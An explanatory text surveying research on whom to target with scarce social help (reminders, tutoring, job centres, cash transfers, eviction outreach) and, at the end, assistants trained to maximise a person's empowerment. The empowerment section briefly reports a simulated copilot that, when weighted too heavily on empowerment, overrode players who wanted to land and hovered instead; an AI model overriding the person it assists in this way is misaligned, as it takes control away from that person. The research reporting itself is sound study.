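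Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2024), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, asked what would have happened in 2017 if staff could have sent reminders to only half of the 25,167 students. They compared several ways of choosing that half. One was the usual approach of targeting risk, which meant reminding the students least likely to apply without a reminder. Another used a causal forest, which repeatedly divides students by characteristics such as age and grades to find groups in which the reminders had different effects. It then averages the results of thousands of these divisions to estimate the effect on each kind of student.

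A third method used a simple formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α(x) + βt

Here p is the chance that a student applies on time, and t is 1 if the student gets reminders and 0 otherwise. α(x) reflects how likely a student with characteristics x is to apply without reminders, and β is the effect of the reminders, assumed to be the same for everyone on this scale. The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of applying. If reminders doubled everyone's odds, a student with a 10% chance would rise to 18%, one with a 50% chance to 67%, and one with a 90% chance to 95%. Students in the middle therefore get priority under this formula, because their chances rise the most.

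Because reminders were assigned at random, the researchers could estimate each method's result from the students it would have chosen, some of whom had received reminders and some of whom had not. They tested each method on students they had not used to build it.

| Which half of the students gets reminders | Share of the gain from reminding everyone |
|---|---|
| A random half | 50% |
| Those least likely to apply | Less than a third |
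| Those with the largest effects, according to the causal forest | About 68% (95% confidence interval 60% to 77%) |
| Those with the largest effects, according to the simple formula | About 75% (67% to 84%) |

Sending reminders to the students who seemed to need them most worked less well than sending them to students chosen at random. Athey and colleagues suggest that a text message can prompt a student who is close to applying to do so, but does little for one who is far from it. Some of the students unlikely to apply had also left college, and reminders had less effect on them. Choosing the students most likely to apply worked well here, but the researchers point out that nobody could have known this without the experiment.

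The simple formula probably did better than the forest because effects are hard to estimate, even with thousands of students. The formula estimated only a single number for the reminders and took everything else from predictions of who would apply anyway, and those predictions are much easier to make. So accurate prediction was useful once the researchers had evidence about how risk and benefit were related.

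A college could remind every student, since texts cost little and the researchers found no sign that reminders discouraged anyone. The experiment also measured whether students applied by a non-binding deadline, which is only a rough proxy for whether they received the money or stayed in college. The comparison matters more for expensive help such as tutoring, though the pattern there may differ.

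### Five trials compared

Sharma and Wilder (2025), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, compared two ways of choosing whom to help, using data from five randomised trials. In each trial, they trained one model to predict baseline risk, using only people who had received no help, and another to predict treatment effects, using people who had received help and people who had not. They then used data they had set aside to calculate how much the people each model selected would have benefited from help.

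| Trial | Outcome | Targeting estimated effects, compared with targeting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Large grants to very poor families in India | Household spending | No clear difference |
| Job training in the National Supported Work programme | Income in 1978 | Somewhat better, but within the margin of error |
| A licorice solution for patients having surgery | Sore throat four hours later | No clear difference |
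| Acupuncture for chronic headaches | Headache severity after a year | No clear difference |
| Small kindergarten classes in Tennessee | Test scores | Significantly better |

In every trial except the job training one, people at higher risk tended to benefit more, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish the pattern. Targeting the people at highest risk usually looked slightly better than choosing at random, but never by more than the margin of error. In four of the five trials, the data were also not good enough to show a reliable advantage from targeting the people predicted to benefit most. A policymaker who used one of these trials to build a model of who would benefit might therefore have gained nothing from it.

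Sharma and Wilder then simulated a model that could estimate effects well. They ranked people by a score based partly on each person's actual outcome, which nobody would know when choosing whom to help. With this score, targeting effects produced significantly more total benefit than targeting risk in all five trials. The size of the advantage is probably exaggerated, because a score based on actual outcomes also picks out people who happened to be lucky. But the result suggests that better data on effects would be worth having.

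Organisations often have no clean trial, only ordinary records in which the people who got help may differ from those who didn't. To imitate this, the researchers deleted up to 40% of the data, removing treated people who had done well and untreated people who had done badly. When the score was otherwise accurate, targeting people by the resulting biased estimates of the effects still produced at least as much total benefit as targeting by risk.

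These comparisons count everyone's gains equally, but a policymaker may care more about people who start out worse off, so Sharma and Wilder repeated them with two other social welfare functions. One gave a person at the 75th percentile of risk twice the weight of a person at the 25th. The other, Nash welfare, ranks policies by the geometric mean of people's outcomes, which favours gains to those who have least. In the simulation, targeting by effect still usually did better than targeting by risk, but targeting by risk did better for the Indian families under Nash welfare when the data were badly biased.

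With the accurate score and 10% of the data removed, a policymaker would have to count the person at the 75th percentile about 26 to 70 times as much as the person at the 25th to reverse the result in four of the trials. In the Tennessee trial, even a weight of 100, the highest tested, was not enough. But with the models that policymakers could actually have built, targeting risk did at least as well for the Indian families and the surgery patients without any extra weight. So the choice between the two methods depended more on the quality of the data than on how much the policymaker cared about inequality.

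### Reasons to target risk anyway

Some people think help should go first to those who are worst off, even if others would gain more from it. Liu and colleagues accept that there can be strong moral reasons for this. They add that this approach is easier to defend politically because it fits many people's sense of who deserves help.

Giving priority to the worst-off can lead to different choices than ranking people by risk. In the tutoring example, suppose the school counts a failure avoided by Amir or Beth three times as much as one avoided by Carla or Dev. The weighted benefits are then 0.15 for Amir, 0.30 for Beth, 0.40 for Carla and 0.20 for Dev, so the school should tutor Carla and Beth. It would choose Amir and Beth only if the weight were above eight. A school that ranks students by risk is acting as if it used such a weight, even if no one there would endorse it.

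Someone who believes that the worst-off have a right to help, regardless of how much they gain, will not be persuaded by this calculation. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison doesn't address such views. The belief seems more plausible for some kinds of help than others. Many US communities have allocated housing support with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which scores how vulnerable a homeless person is. A room helps someone who sleeps in it tonight, even if that person is homeless again in two years. Tutoring Amir is harder to justify this way, especially to Carla, if he remains almost certain to fail.

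The practical reason to target risk is that it is much easier to estimate than benefit. A school can estimate students' risk of failing from old records, but to estimate the effect of tutoring it has to compare similar students with and without tutoring, because nobody can observe the same student both ways. Suppose there are two kinds of student, 200 of each, and about half of each kind fail. If none of them gets tutoring, the school can estimate each kind's failure rate with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 3.5 percentage points. If it tutors half of each kind at random, the standard error of each effect is about 7 points. To decide which kind to prioritise, the school has to compare the two effects, and the standard error of the difference is about 10 points. The school might therefore be unable to tell which kind benefits more, even if tutoring is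 far more useful to one than to the other.

*Annotation-Assisted Learning of Treatment Policies From Multimodal Electronic Health Records* (2025) cites research in which targeting risk was competitive when samples were small or when risk and benefit were closely related. An organisation in either situation could reasonably start by targeting risk while it collects better evidence.

Old records can also mislead about risk. Wang and colleagues describe a hospital model that learned that patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. Doctors had often sent these patients to intensive care, and the better treatment reduced their risk. If the hospital had used the score to decide who needed less attention, it could have withdrawn the care that was keeping those patients well. A model trained on people who received help does not measure what their risk would be without it,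 although its predictions may be very accurate as long as the help continues.

### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, when someone then uses the prediction to make a decision about that person. One example is a college that trains a model to predict each applicant's first-year grades and admits those with the highest predictions. The term doesn't cover a college that admits everyone above a fixed test score, or one that trains a model to copy its admissions officers.

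Developers usually promise that these systems will be accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the systems fail to meet those standards because of seven flaws that engineers cannot easily fix.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | When judges set higher bail because of a predicted reoffence, they can make reoffending more likely |
| The target differs from what people care about | Courts want to know about future crimes, but the records show only arrests |
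| The training data differ from the place of use | Some US courts use a pretrial tool although violent reoffending in their area is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's data, so they detain too many people |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs nearly matched COMPAS, a pretrial tool with access to 137 |
| Errors fall unequally on different groups | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a score that is equally well calibrated for both cannot guarantee them the same rate of false alarms |
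| Proper appeals take away the savings | A Dutch system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, often on the basis of incorrect data that they had no way to challenge |
| People respond to the system | A proposed score for allocating kidneys could have rewarded patients whose kidneys failed young, and so weakened their reason to look after them |

The researchers searched 387 reports, articles and web pages and found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization. They examined eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and ImpactPro, and found concrete or partial evidence of all seven flaws in every one. They conclude that people should presume such systems illegitimate unless developers show otherwise before using them. At present, they say, campaigners have to prove harm again and again.

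The evidence behind the total varies in strength. "Partial" can mean that other researchers found the flaw in a similar system, or that Wang and colleagues argued for it themselves. All seven findings for Velogica, a life insurance tool, are partial, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a lack of published research and openness. They also chose systems that matter a great deal and have enough documentation to criticise, so the eight may not be typical. Finding a flaw does not show how much harm it does, or whether the system is worse than what it replaced.

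The tutoring example illustrates the first flaw, and researchers disagree about how common it is. In 2015 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argued that many decisions require only a prediction. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because they already know what umbrellas do. Their main example was hip and knee replacement for older Americans, who gain little from surgery if they die within a year. They estimated that moving operations away from the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but delay surgery for 38,533 patients who would have survived the year.

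Wang and colleagues object that the model ignores how much each patient would gain from surgery. This is persuasive, since a patient in severe pain might accept a high risk. They also object that nearly four people would wait for every futile operation avoided. This objection is weaker, because other patients would have their operations sooner, which partly offsets the delays.

### Are human decisions any better?

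Defenders of these systems reply that people share many of the same flaws. A judge who decides whom to detain also has to predict what the defendant will do, may be biased, and may not be able to explain the decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, so some of their objections apply to almost any way of making the decision.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, which shares two authors with the critique, answers that a model should be compared with an organisation's procedures, not with a single person. Because individuals are unreliable, organisations rarely leave lending, hiring or admissions to one person's instinct. They have rules, give reasons and hear appeals, and a model can remove these protections. This is a good argument for keeping appeals when an organisation adopts a model, but a weaker one against the model itself,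 because the older procedures often work badly too. The chapter itself cites research by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang showing that US housing authorities gave veterans priority over households with especially heavy rent burdens and rarely explained why.

Doctors in the care programme could use their own judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made the share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%. Changing the target would have corrected much more of the bias than the doctors did, which counts against the view that engineers can do little about these flaws.

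A presumption against predictive systems is still reasonable where a mistake can put someone in jail, and where the person has no other decision-maker to turn to. It is less reasonable where the system makes an offer that people can decline. Wang and colleagues agree that a system needs less justification when it gives out opportunities, when little is at stake or when people can go elsewhere.

They suggest several alternatives. One is a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, which in the tutoring example would do better than ranking by risk. Another is to use broad categories that the public can understand and debate. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, US authorities gave early priority to health workers and older people. Ranking people by predicted risk of death might have saved more lives, but people could not have worked out when their turn would come, and health workers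 would have received no credit for the danger they had accepted. Broad categories have these advantages, but an organisation should still check who benefits from them, as it would with a model.

### Joining prediction to intervention

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026) take a more moderate position in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, although Wang and Kapoor are among their co-authors. They say that prediction alone is enough in many cases, if decision-makers already know what their actions will do, but not enough in just as many others. They describe whether to target risk or benefit as an open debate across medicine, economics and the social sciences. Their main complaint is that organisations often make this choice without noticing, by adopting a tool that someone else built. For example, communities adopted the VI-SPDAT after the federal government required them to have a formal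 way of setting priorities, but its developers had lacked the resources to validate it for such wide use.

To avoid this, Raji and colleagues want developers to start with the decision that the prediction will inform. For example, a school should ask how tutoring affects different students before it asks who is likely to fail. Where past help has affected the records, they recommend predicting each person's outcome both with and without help, which would have revealed the problem with the asthma patients.

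They would also measure separately whether a system changes decisions and whether those decisions change outcomes. If tutors ignore the scores, the school needs to change how it presents them or how staff work, but if tutors act on the scores and students still fail, the school needs to offer a different kind of help. Comparing only failure rates before and after the school adopts the system could not distinguish these cases.

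Raji and colleagues do not report a trial in which following their proposed framework led to better results. Following it would also take more time and data than many organisations have. But it addresses a weakness in targeting by risk or by benefit, since both treat the available help as fixed. Ranking by benefit would leave Amir without a tutor every year, while ranking by risk would give him one who barely helps. Raji and colleagues argue that when help does little for the worst-off people, the organisation should consider more intensive support, which for Amir might mean finding out why he is failing.

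## When serving more people does more good than predicting better

An organisation that has chosen the right quantity to predict must still decide how to spend its next grant. A job centre, for example, could buy better data so that its model makes fewer mistakes about who will struggle to find work, or it could hire another caseworker and see more people while keeping its current model.

### A model of finding the worst-off

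*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) uses a model with four quantities to compare serving more people with predicting better in programmes that try to reach those most in need.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the job centre |
|---|---|---|
| β | Target group: the share of people who count as worst-off | The 20% who will be out of work longest |
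| α | Screening capacity: the share of people staff can see | 20% |
| R² | The share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 |
| V | Value: the share of the target group that staff see | To be calculated |

Staff start with the person whose predicted outcome is worst and work down the list until they run out of time. Seeing someone outside the target group uses up a place but does no other harm.

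Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues then assume that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, and that the errors are unrelated to the predictions. This gives

V = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(α), Φ⁻¹(β); √R²) / β

Here Φ⁻¹(α) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share α of the population below it. Φ₂ is the chance that the prediction and the outcome, which follow bell curves and have correlation √R², both fall below their cutoffs.

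Suppose 1,000 people register at the job centre and 200 of them are in the target group. If the centre saw 200 people at random, it would find 40 members of that group.

| | People seen | Target group members found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current system | 200 | 87 | 44% |
| Capacity raised from 20% to 40% | 400 | 138 | 69% |
| R² raised from 0.25 to 0.45 | 200 | 109 | 54% |

### The prediction-access ratio

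The prediction-access ratio divides the gain from serving more people by the gain from predicting better:

ratio = [V(α + Δ, R²) − V(α, R²)] / [V(α, R² + Δ) − V(α, R²)]

In the job centre, Δ is 0.2 and the ratio is about 25.4 / 10.8, or 2.4. To turn this into a decision, the centre compares it with the costs. It should expand capacity if

cost of the extra capacity / cost of the better predictions < ratio

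and improve the predictions otherwise. If 200 more interviews cost €40,000 and better data cost €20,000, the cost ratio is 2, so the centre should pay for interviews. It would spend about €790 for each extra person found, compared with about €930 if it bought the data. If the data cost only €10,000, the cost ratio would be 4 and the data would be the better purchase.

A ratio above 1 isn't enough to justify expansion, because a point of capacity and a point of R² cost different amounts. This matters most when capacity is tiny, where Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that the ratio becomes very large. If the centre could see only 1% of people, adding 20 points of capacity would raise the share found from about 4% to 45%, while adding 0.2 to R² would raise it by about one point. But the extra capacity would make the service 21 times as large, and few governments would pay for that.

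### Where better prediction helps most

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues also prove that small improvements in prediction help most when the model explains almost nothing, or when it explains almost everything and capacity exactly matches the size of the target group. The formula shows this pattern for the job centre, with capacity and target group both at 20%.

| Starting R² | Gain in share found from adding 0.01 to R² | Gain from adding one point of capacity |
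|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 points | 1.0 point |
| 0.25 | 0.6 points | 1.5 points |
| 0.99 | 5.6 points | 2.1 points |

The first improvement is large because ranking people well depends on the correlation, √R². Explaining 1% of the variation gives a correlation of 0.1, which is enough to start moving the right people up the list. The last improvement is large because many people have outcomes close to the cut-off, where tiny errors put them on the wrong side. With an R² of 0.99, the centre would still miss 5.6% of the target group.

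Between these extremes, expanding capacity usually helps more than improving prediction. A small increase in capacity lets a programme find at least as many people as an equal increase in R² when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and capacity is no larger than the target group. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues say that most real programmes operate in roughly this range and that high-R² systems are rare.

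### German jobseekers

To see whether the pattern holds outside the bell-curve model, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues used German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 periods of unemployment that began between 2010 and 2015. They trained a model on people who became unemployed in 2010 and 2011 to predict how many days each person would stay out of work, and tested it on people who became unemployed in 2015. The target group was the roughly 15% who were out of work for more than a year, which is how German law defines long-term unemployment.

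The model's R² was 0.15, which is typical for predictions about people's lives. An office that saw the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment would have found 28% of the target group, and one that saw 25% would have found 56%. To find three quarters of the target group, an office needed to see roughly 40% of all jobseekers, about 25 percentage points more than the group's own share.

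The researchers then compared adding 0.1 to capacity with adding 0.1 to R². When the office chose people at random, better prediction helped more once capacity reached 10%. With the trained model, extra capacity continued to help more at higher capacity levels. They simulated better prediction by shrinking all the model's errors in the same proportion, but real improvements seldom reduce errors so evenly.

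A decision tree with only four levels of questions, small enough to fit on a sheet of paper, found between 1% and 8% fewer members of the target group than the full model. An office could make up the difference by seeing somewhat more people, and caseworkers could explain the tree's decisions.

Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, returned to German unemployment with records up to 2021. They modelled better prediction more realistically, by adding real groups of data one at a time, such as personal characteristics and employment history. Most of the benefit came from data on a person's past dealings with the employment agency, and the other groups added little. An agency that already holds this history might therefore do well to use a simple rule and spend the rest of its money on staff. Neither study measured whether seeing a caseworker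 shortened anyone's unemployment, so the results concern only who would be found.

### When the goal is different

The share of the worst-off found is only one measure of success. Perdomo (2024), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, had earlier studied programmes that want the largest total benefit, a simple case of a social welfare function. People gain different amounts from help, the gains follow a bell curve, and the model predicts each person's gain. For small steps, the prediction-access ratio is then roughly

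γ / α

where γ² is the share of the variation in gains that the model explains. If the model explains 1% of the variation, γ is 0.1, and a programme that can serve 1% of people has a ratio of 10. When the gain is all or nothing, such as finding a job or not, the ratio is almost always higher. Perdomo's explanation is that if help is good for most people, helping two of them usually beats a painstaking search for the one who would gain most.

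Whether serving more people does more good than predicting better can depend heavily on how benefit is measured, as a study of cash payments in Ethiopia shows. Many poor countries decide who gets cash by surveying households about signs of poverty, then using a model to estimate how poor each one is. Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues simulated such a programme with a 2015 survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. They assumed a cost of $13 to collect data on each household and a payment of $100, both adjusted for local prices. The programme started with data on 20% of households and enough money to pay 5%.

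They first counted the poor households that received money. By this measure, a small increase in capacity did far more than a small increase in data. But the extra capacity also cost about eight times as much per household, which cancelled out its advantage, so the programme already had about the right balance between the two.

Then they used a standard measure from development economics that gives more weight to poorer households. The benefit of a payment b to a household that consumes w a year is

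[(w + b)^(1−ρ) − w^(1−ρ)] / (1 − ρ)

with ρ set to 3. Under this formula, $100 is worth nearly seven times as much to a household living on $400 a year as to one living on $800. Counting poor households treats the two alike, so it gives no credit for telling them apart. With the new measure, the same programme should have spent less on capacity and more on data.

Planners can also change the size of the payment. With data on 20% of households, large payments to a few households scored better on the new measure when the budget was small, and smaller payments to many scored better when it was large.

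### The Wisconsin warning system

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System made individual predictions for students across the state, and Perdomo and colleagues asked whether predicting at the individual level was necessary. Given one student who graduated on time and one who did not, the system ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time.

The scores were too low, though, especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students had scores of around 35% and non-White students around 60%. A school that worked down the list would therefore have reached White students before non-White students with the same risk, although one of the system's aims was to reduce racial gaps.

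The high-risk label may have raised graduation rates by five points, which would be a large gain, about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. Labeling a student moderate risk instead of low risk may have added about two points, but that estimate is also consistent with no effect. Liu and colleagues report that the state ran the system from 2012 to 2023 without systematically recording what help students received, so it is hard to tell whether schools gave too little help or the wrong kind.

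Perdomo and colleagues then trained two new models on about 160,000 students and tested them on about 40,000 others. One used all the available data, including each student's test scores, absences and race. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as budgets, class sizes and local incomes. The researchers compared the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chance of graduating under each model, because the state labeled about 11% of students high-risk.

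| | All data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the selected students who graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Attendance rate | 88% | 91% |
| Share who were male | 63% | 52.5% |

The model that used individual data found students at somewhat higher risk. But if help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, helping either group of 4,400 would produce about 220 extra graduates, so the extra accuracy would make no difference.

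This conclusion depends on help working equally well for both groups, which nobody has tested. If help works best for students at the highest risk, the individual model would do better. Perdomo and colleagues suspect the opposite, because the students chosen by school had better attendance and test scores and were closer to graduating.

School-level selection misses some struggling students at better-resourced schools. About 10% of the test students had less than a 90% chance of graduating according to the individual model but were not selected by the school-level model. Staff at their schools probably had more time for them. Selecting whole schools could also let the state provide help that can't be targeted at individual students, such as smaller classes. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools produced 10% of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that data on whole schools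 and districts offered "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes".

### Groups or individuals

The Wisconsin result depends on large differences between schools. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2024) generalized this argument in *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low*. Suppose a school district can pay for 100 tutoring places, but identifying the students who need them would take a fifth of the money. Even with perfect predictions, it could then help only 80 students. If 90% of students at one large school need tutoring, the district could give all 100 places to students there without predictions and help about 90. If 60% of students need tutoring at every school, giving the places to one school would help only about 60, and the district should pay for predictions.

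In the full model, staff at each chosen school can also exclude most of the best-performing students. Shirali and colleagues prove that individual prediction is better only when inequality between groups is low and the budget is high. Choosing groups works better with a small budget because the worst-off school alone has enough students to use it up. They illustrate this with household incomes in eight school districts around Los Angeles, assuming that prediction cost 20% of the budget. Choosing districts did better there and in New York, while choosing individuals did better in Utah, where districts were more alike.

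In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) reached similar conclusions after adding privacy protection, which matters because getting an anti-poverty payment can reveal to neighbours that someone is poor. They limited how much anyone could learn about one person from the help that others received. The strictness of this limit had little effect on whether it was better to target groups or individuals. Small budgets, expensive data and unpredictable individual outcomes still favoured targeting groups.

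Choosing groups well may also take less data than researchers usually assume. Casacuberta and Hardt (2026), in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates*, point out that a group whose benefit is far above or below the cut-off is easy to sort, and that confusing two groups near the cut-off loses little because their benefits are similar. Measuring the benefit in each of M groups to within ε takes a number of observations proportional to M/ε². Getting within a fraction ε of the best possible total takes only about M/ε, unless too many groups cluster around the cut-off. With ten schools and ε = 0.1, those figures are 1,000 and 100, before multiplying by constants. Small samples from five randomised trials led to nearly the best choices, although the researchers had to treat the estimates from each full trial as the truth.

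Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, object that Shirali and colleagues' model doesn't fit eviction outreach in St. Louis, where workers knock on doors to tell tenants about help. No local administrator steers the workers away from tenants who are safe, so a team that covers a whole neighbourhood spends most of its time on buildings where nobody faces eviction. Workers also travel less per visit when the homes are close together.

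Mashiat and colleagues used risk scores and court records for 26,770 properties. High-risk buildings were widely scattered in St. Louis, even though it is one of the most segregated cities in the United States. In St. Louis County, tenants faced eviction cases at 24.7% of the properties that the model labelled high-risk and 0.5% of the rest. Assuming that a visit cuts the chance of eviction by 30%, a budget large enough to visit every property in three neighbourhoods would prevent 12 evictions if spent on whole neighbourhoods and 67 if spent on high-risk properties. Both numbers would change in proportion to the assumed effect of a visit.

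The size of the advantage is uncertain. *Beyond Eviction Prediction* (2024) reports an earlier simulation in which risk-based visits reached only 8.5% more eviction-prone properties than neighbourhood outreach in the same time. Still, individual targeting did better in both simulations. When a problem is rare even in the worst neighbourhoods, as eviction is, outreach workers can't work out which homes to visit from the neighbourhood alone.

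### The cost of waiting

Better predictions often take time as well as money, and people may come to harm while an organisation waits for more data. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, modelled a planner who learns more about everyone in each period, from data such as exam results or missed rent payments. In each period, some people also drop out of school or lose their homes, and the planner can then no longer help them.

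Suppose a school has 100 students with a 50% chance of leaving each year and 100 with a 5% chance, but cannot yet tell them apart. It has 100 places in a programme that stops every participant from leaving, and it wants to prevent as many departures as possible over the next four years. If it fills the places at random now, it will prevent about 56 departures. If it waits two years and can then identify every high-risk student, only about 25 of them will still be enrolled, and the programme will prevent about 26 departures.

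Waiting can even make the ranking worse. The people at highest risk are the easiest to recognise, but they are the first to leave. The planner learns more about each person who remains, but those people are more alike and so harder to rank. Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe show that high inequality in risk and a large budget both favour acting early. Waiting makes more sense when risks are similar, few people leave in each period and the budget covers only a few people. In the model, each person's risk stays constant without help, so it doesn't cover a student whose trouble starts later.

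### Rankings when places are scarce

Capacity also affects how a ranking divides help between groups. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares strict ranking, which serves everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, with a weighted system that gives each category a fixed share of places.

Suppose 100 people from Eastside and 100 from Westside apply for housing support. A model classifies 80 of the Eastside applicants and 20 of the Westside applicants as high risk, and the rest as medium risk. The weighted system reserves 60% of places for high-risk applicants and 40% for medium-risk applicants.

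| Places | Strict ranking: share helped | Weighted system: share helped |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eastside 90%, Westside 60% | Eastside 84%, Westside 66% |
| 50 | Eastside 40%, Westside 10% | Eastside 28%, Westside 22% |

Under strict ranking, Eastside applicants are 1.5 times as likely as Westside applicants to get a place when there are 150 places, and four times as likely when there are 50. Under the weighted system, the ratio stays at about 1.3. Moon and Guha show that strict ranking can make this ratio arbitrarily large as the number of places shrinks.

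If Eastside applicants really are in more danger, the difference may be justified, and the weighted system would turn away some people who need help more. But if the model underestimates risk in Westside, a shortage of places makes that error more harmful, and adding places would reduce the harm even if nobody found the error.

### When better prediction is worth more

Some programmes cannot expand. A hospital cannot order more donor kidneys, and a job centre may be unable to recruit caseworkers at any wage it can afford. The prediction-access ratio is irrelevant in such cases because better prediction is the only improvement available. The job centre could still find 22 more people who need help by raising R² to 0.45.

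Better prediction is also worth more when seeing the wrong person does harm. Doubling the job centre's capacity brings in 51 more members of the target group and 149 more people outside it. Improving the predictions instead brings in 22 more members and 22 fewer outsiders. If seeing an outsider does more than about 17% as much harm as seeing a member does good, improving the predictions does more net good than doubling capacity, before counting costs.

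The harm from a voluntary interview about job training is probably well below that level. Perdomo excludes invasive medical tests from the earlier result because they can injure healthy patients or lead to a wrong diagnosis. School warning labels fall somewhere in between. Christopher Lyons, a Black student who graduated from high school in Kenosha, Wisconsin, in 2022, told The Markup that the state's system makes students of color feel "like they automatically have less". If many students feel that way, labelling twice as many of them to find a few more future dropouts could do more harm than good.

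Togo's emergency cash programme during the COVID-19 pandemic is a well-known success for prediction. The government had no full register of household incomes, so it used satellite images to find poor areas and mobile phone records to estimate which phone users were poorest. Emily Aiken and colleagues found that this method missed fewer poor people than choosing whole areas, the government's alternative, but more than a complete household register would have. Togo had little information to start from, which is when the first improvements in prediction are worth most. But the phone records could not rank people who did not use a phone, and reaching them would have required another way to register and pay them.

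## Training an assistant to increase people's control

An assistant that works alongside one person often lacks information about what the person is trying to do. It can guess, but help based on a wrong guess may be worse than no help. Some researchers have therefore tried training assistants to increase a person's control over what happens next, whatever the person then does with that control.

### Measuring control in bits

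In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of control that they called empowerment. It is much narrower than Kabeer's concept, since it covers only how strongly actions affect later events, so "information-theoretic empowerment" is a clearer name. For a person in situation s, it is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

A is the person's next few actions, and S′ is the situation they lead to. H is uncertainty in bits; a fair coin toss has one bit. I is the mutual information, which is how much learning the person's actions would reduce an observer's uncertainty about S′. The maximum is taken over every way the person might choose actions, so E describes what they could do, even if they would actually sit still.

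Suppose Nora is in a locked room with a bed and a chair, and can be at either one a minute from now. She can bring about two different results, so her empowerment is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If someone unlocks the door and she can also reach six places outside, she has eight possible results, so her empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Empowerment is lower when actions have random effects. If Nora's remote control has one button for heating and one for cooling, and both always work, she has 1 bit of empowerment. If each press has a 10% chance of doing the opposite, she has about 0.53 bits. If the remote turns on heating or cooling at random, whichever button she presses, she has 0 bits.

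A robot with the key can add 2 bits to Nora's empowerment by unlocking the door. To do this, it needs to know how the building works, but not where she wants to go. This is the main attraction of empowerment as an objective.

### Helping without guessing the goal

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that operates four doors for a person. The person wants to go through door C, but the robot wrongly infers that they want B and opens it. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would open both B and C. It would have no reason to open A, which is too small for the person, or D, which leads to the same place as C.

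The two approaches were compared in a simulated grid where an assistant could move four heavy blocks that surrounded a simulated person. Each figure comes from 100 trials.

| Assistant | Trials in which the person reached the goal | Average steps in successful trials |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
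| Infers the goal from every square on the grid | 50% | 2.3 |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant moved a block onto the real goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence about where they wanted to go. The empowerment assistant never got stuck this way, but the person took longer to reach the goal. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when the list of candidate goals is short and correct.

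They also tested the idea with 20 people, who played a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most people find the game very hard. Each participant played 50 rounds with each of two software copilots, which could override the player's controls. One copilot trained on the ordinary reward for landing, and the other on

reward = ordinary reward + c × E(player)

Calculating E exactly would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each position and measured the spread of the end points. Participants landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other (p < 0.0001). The empowerment copilot slowed and steadied the craft, which gave players time to steer.

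Players did not clearly feel more in control, though. They rated their control of the craft at 4.7 out of 7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions they had asked. Some comments suggested that the copilot gained stability by limiting players' use of the side thrusters.

The result also depended on c, the weight on empowerment. When c was too large, the copilot overrode players who wanted to land and hovered instead, presumably because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one on the ground.

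### Measuring what people actually do

Klyubin's measure covers everything a person could do, including things they never would. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's actions and later situations when the person behaves as usual. The assistant acts to make this large now and in the future, giving less weight to later moments.

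To estimate it, they train two predictors of what will happen later. One knows the person's latest action and the other does not. The assistant's reward is the gap between them:

reward = log P(later situation | now, person's action) − log P(later situation | now)

Suppose a cook puts an onion in a pot, which makes soup three times as likely as it would have been on average. If soup follows, the assistant receives a reward of log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. It receives no reward if soup was equally likely whatever the cook did, even if the assistant made an excellent soup by itself.

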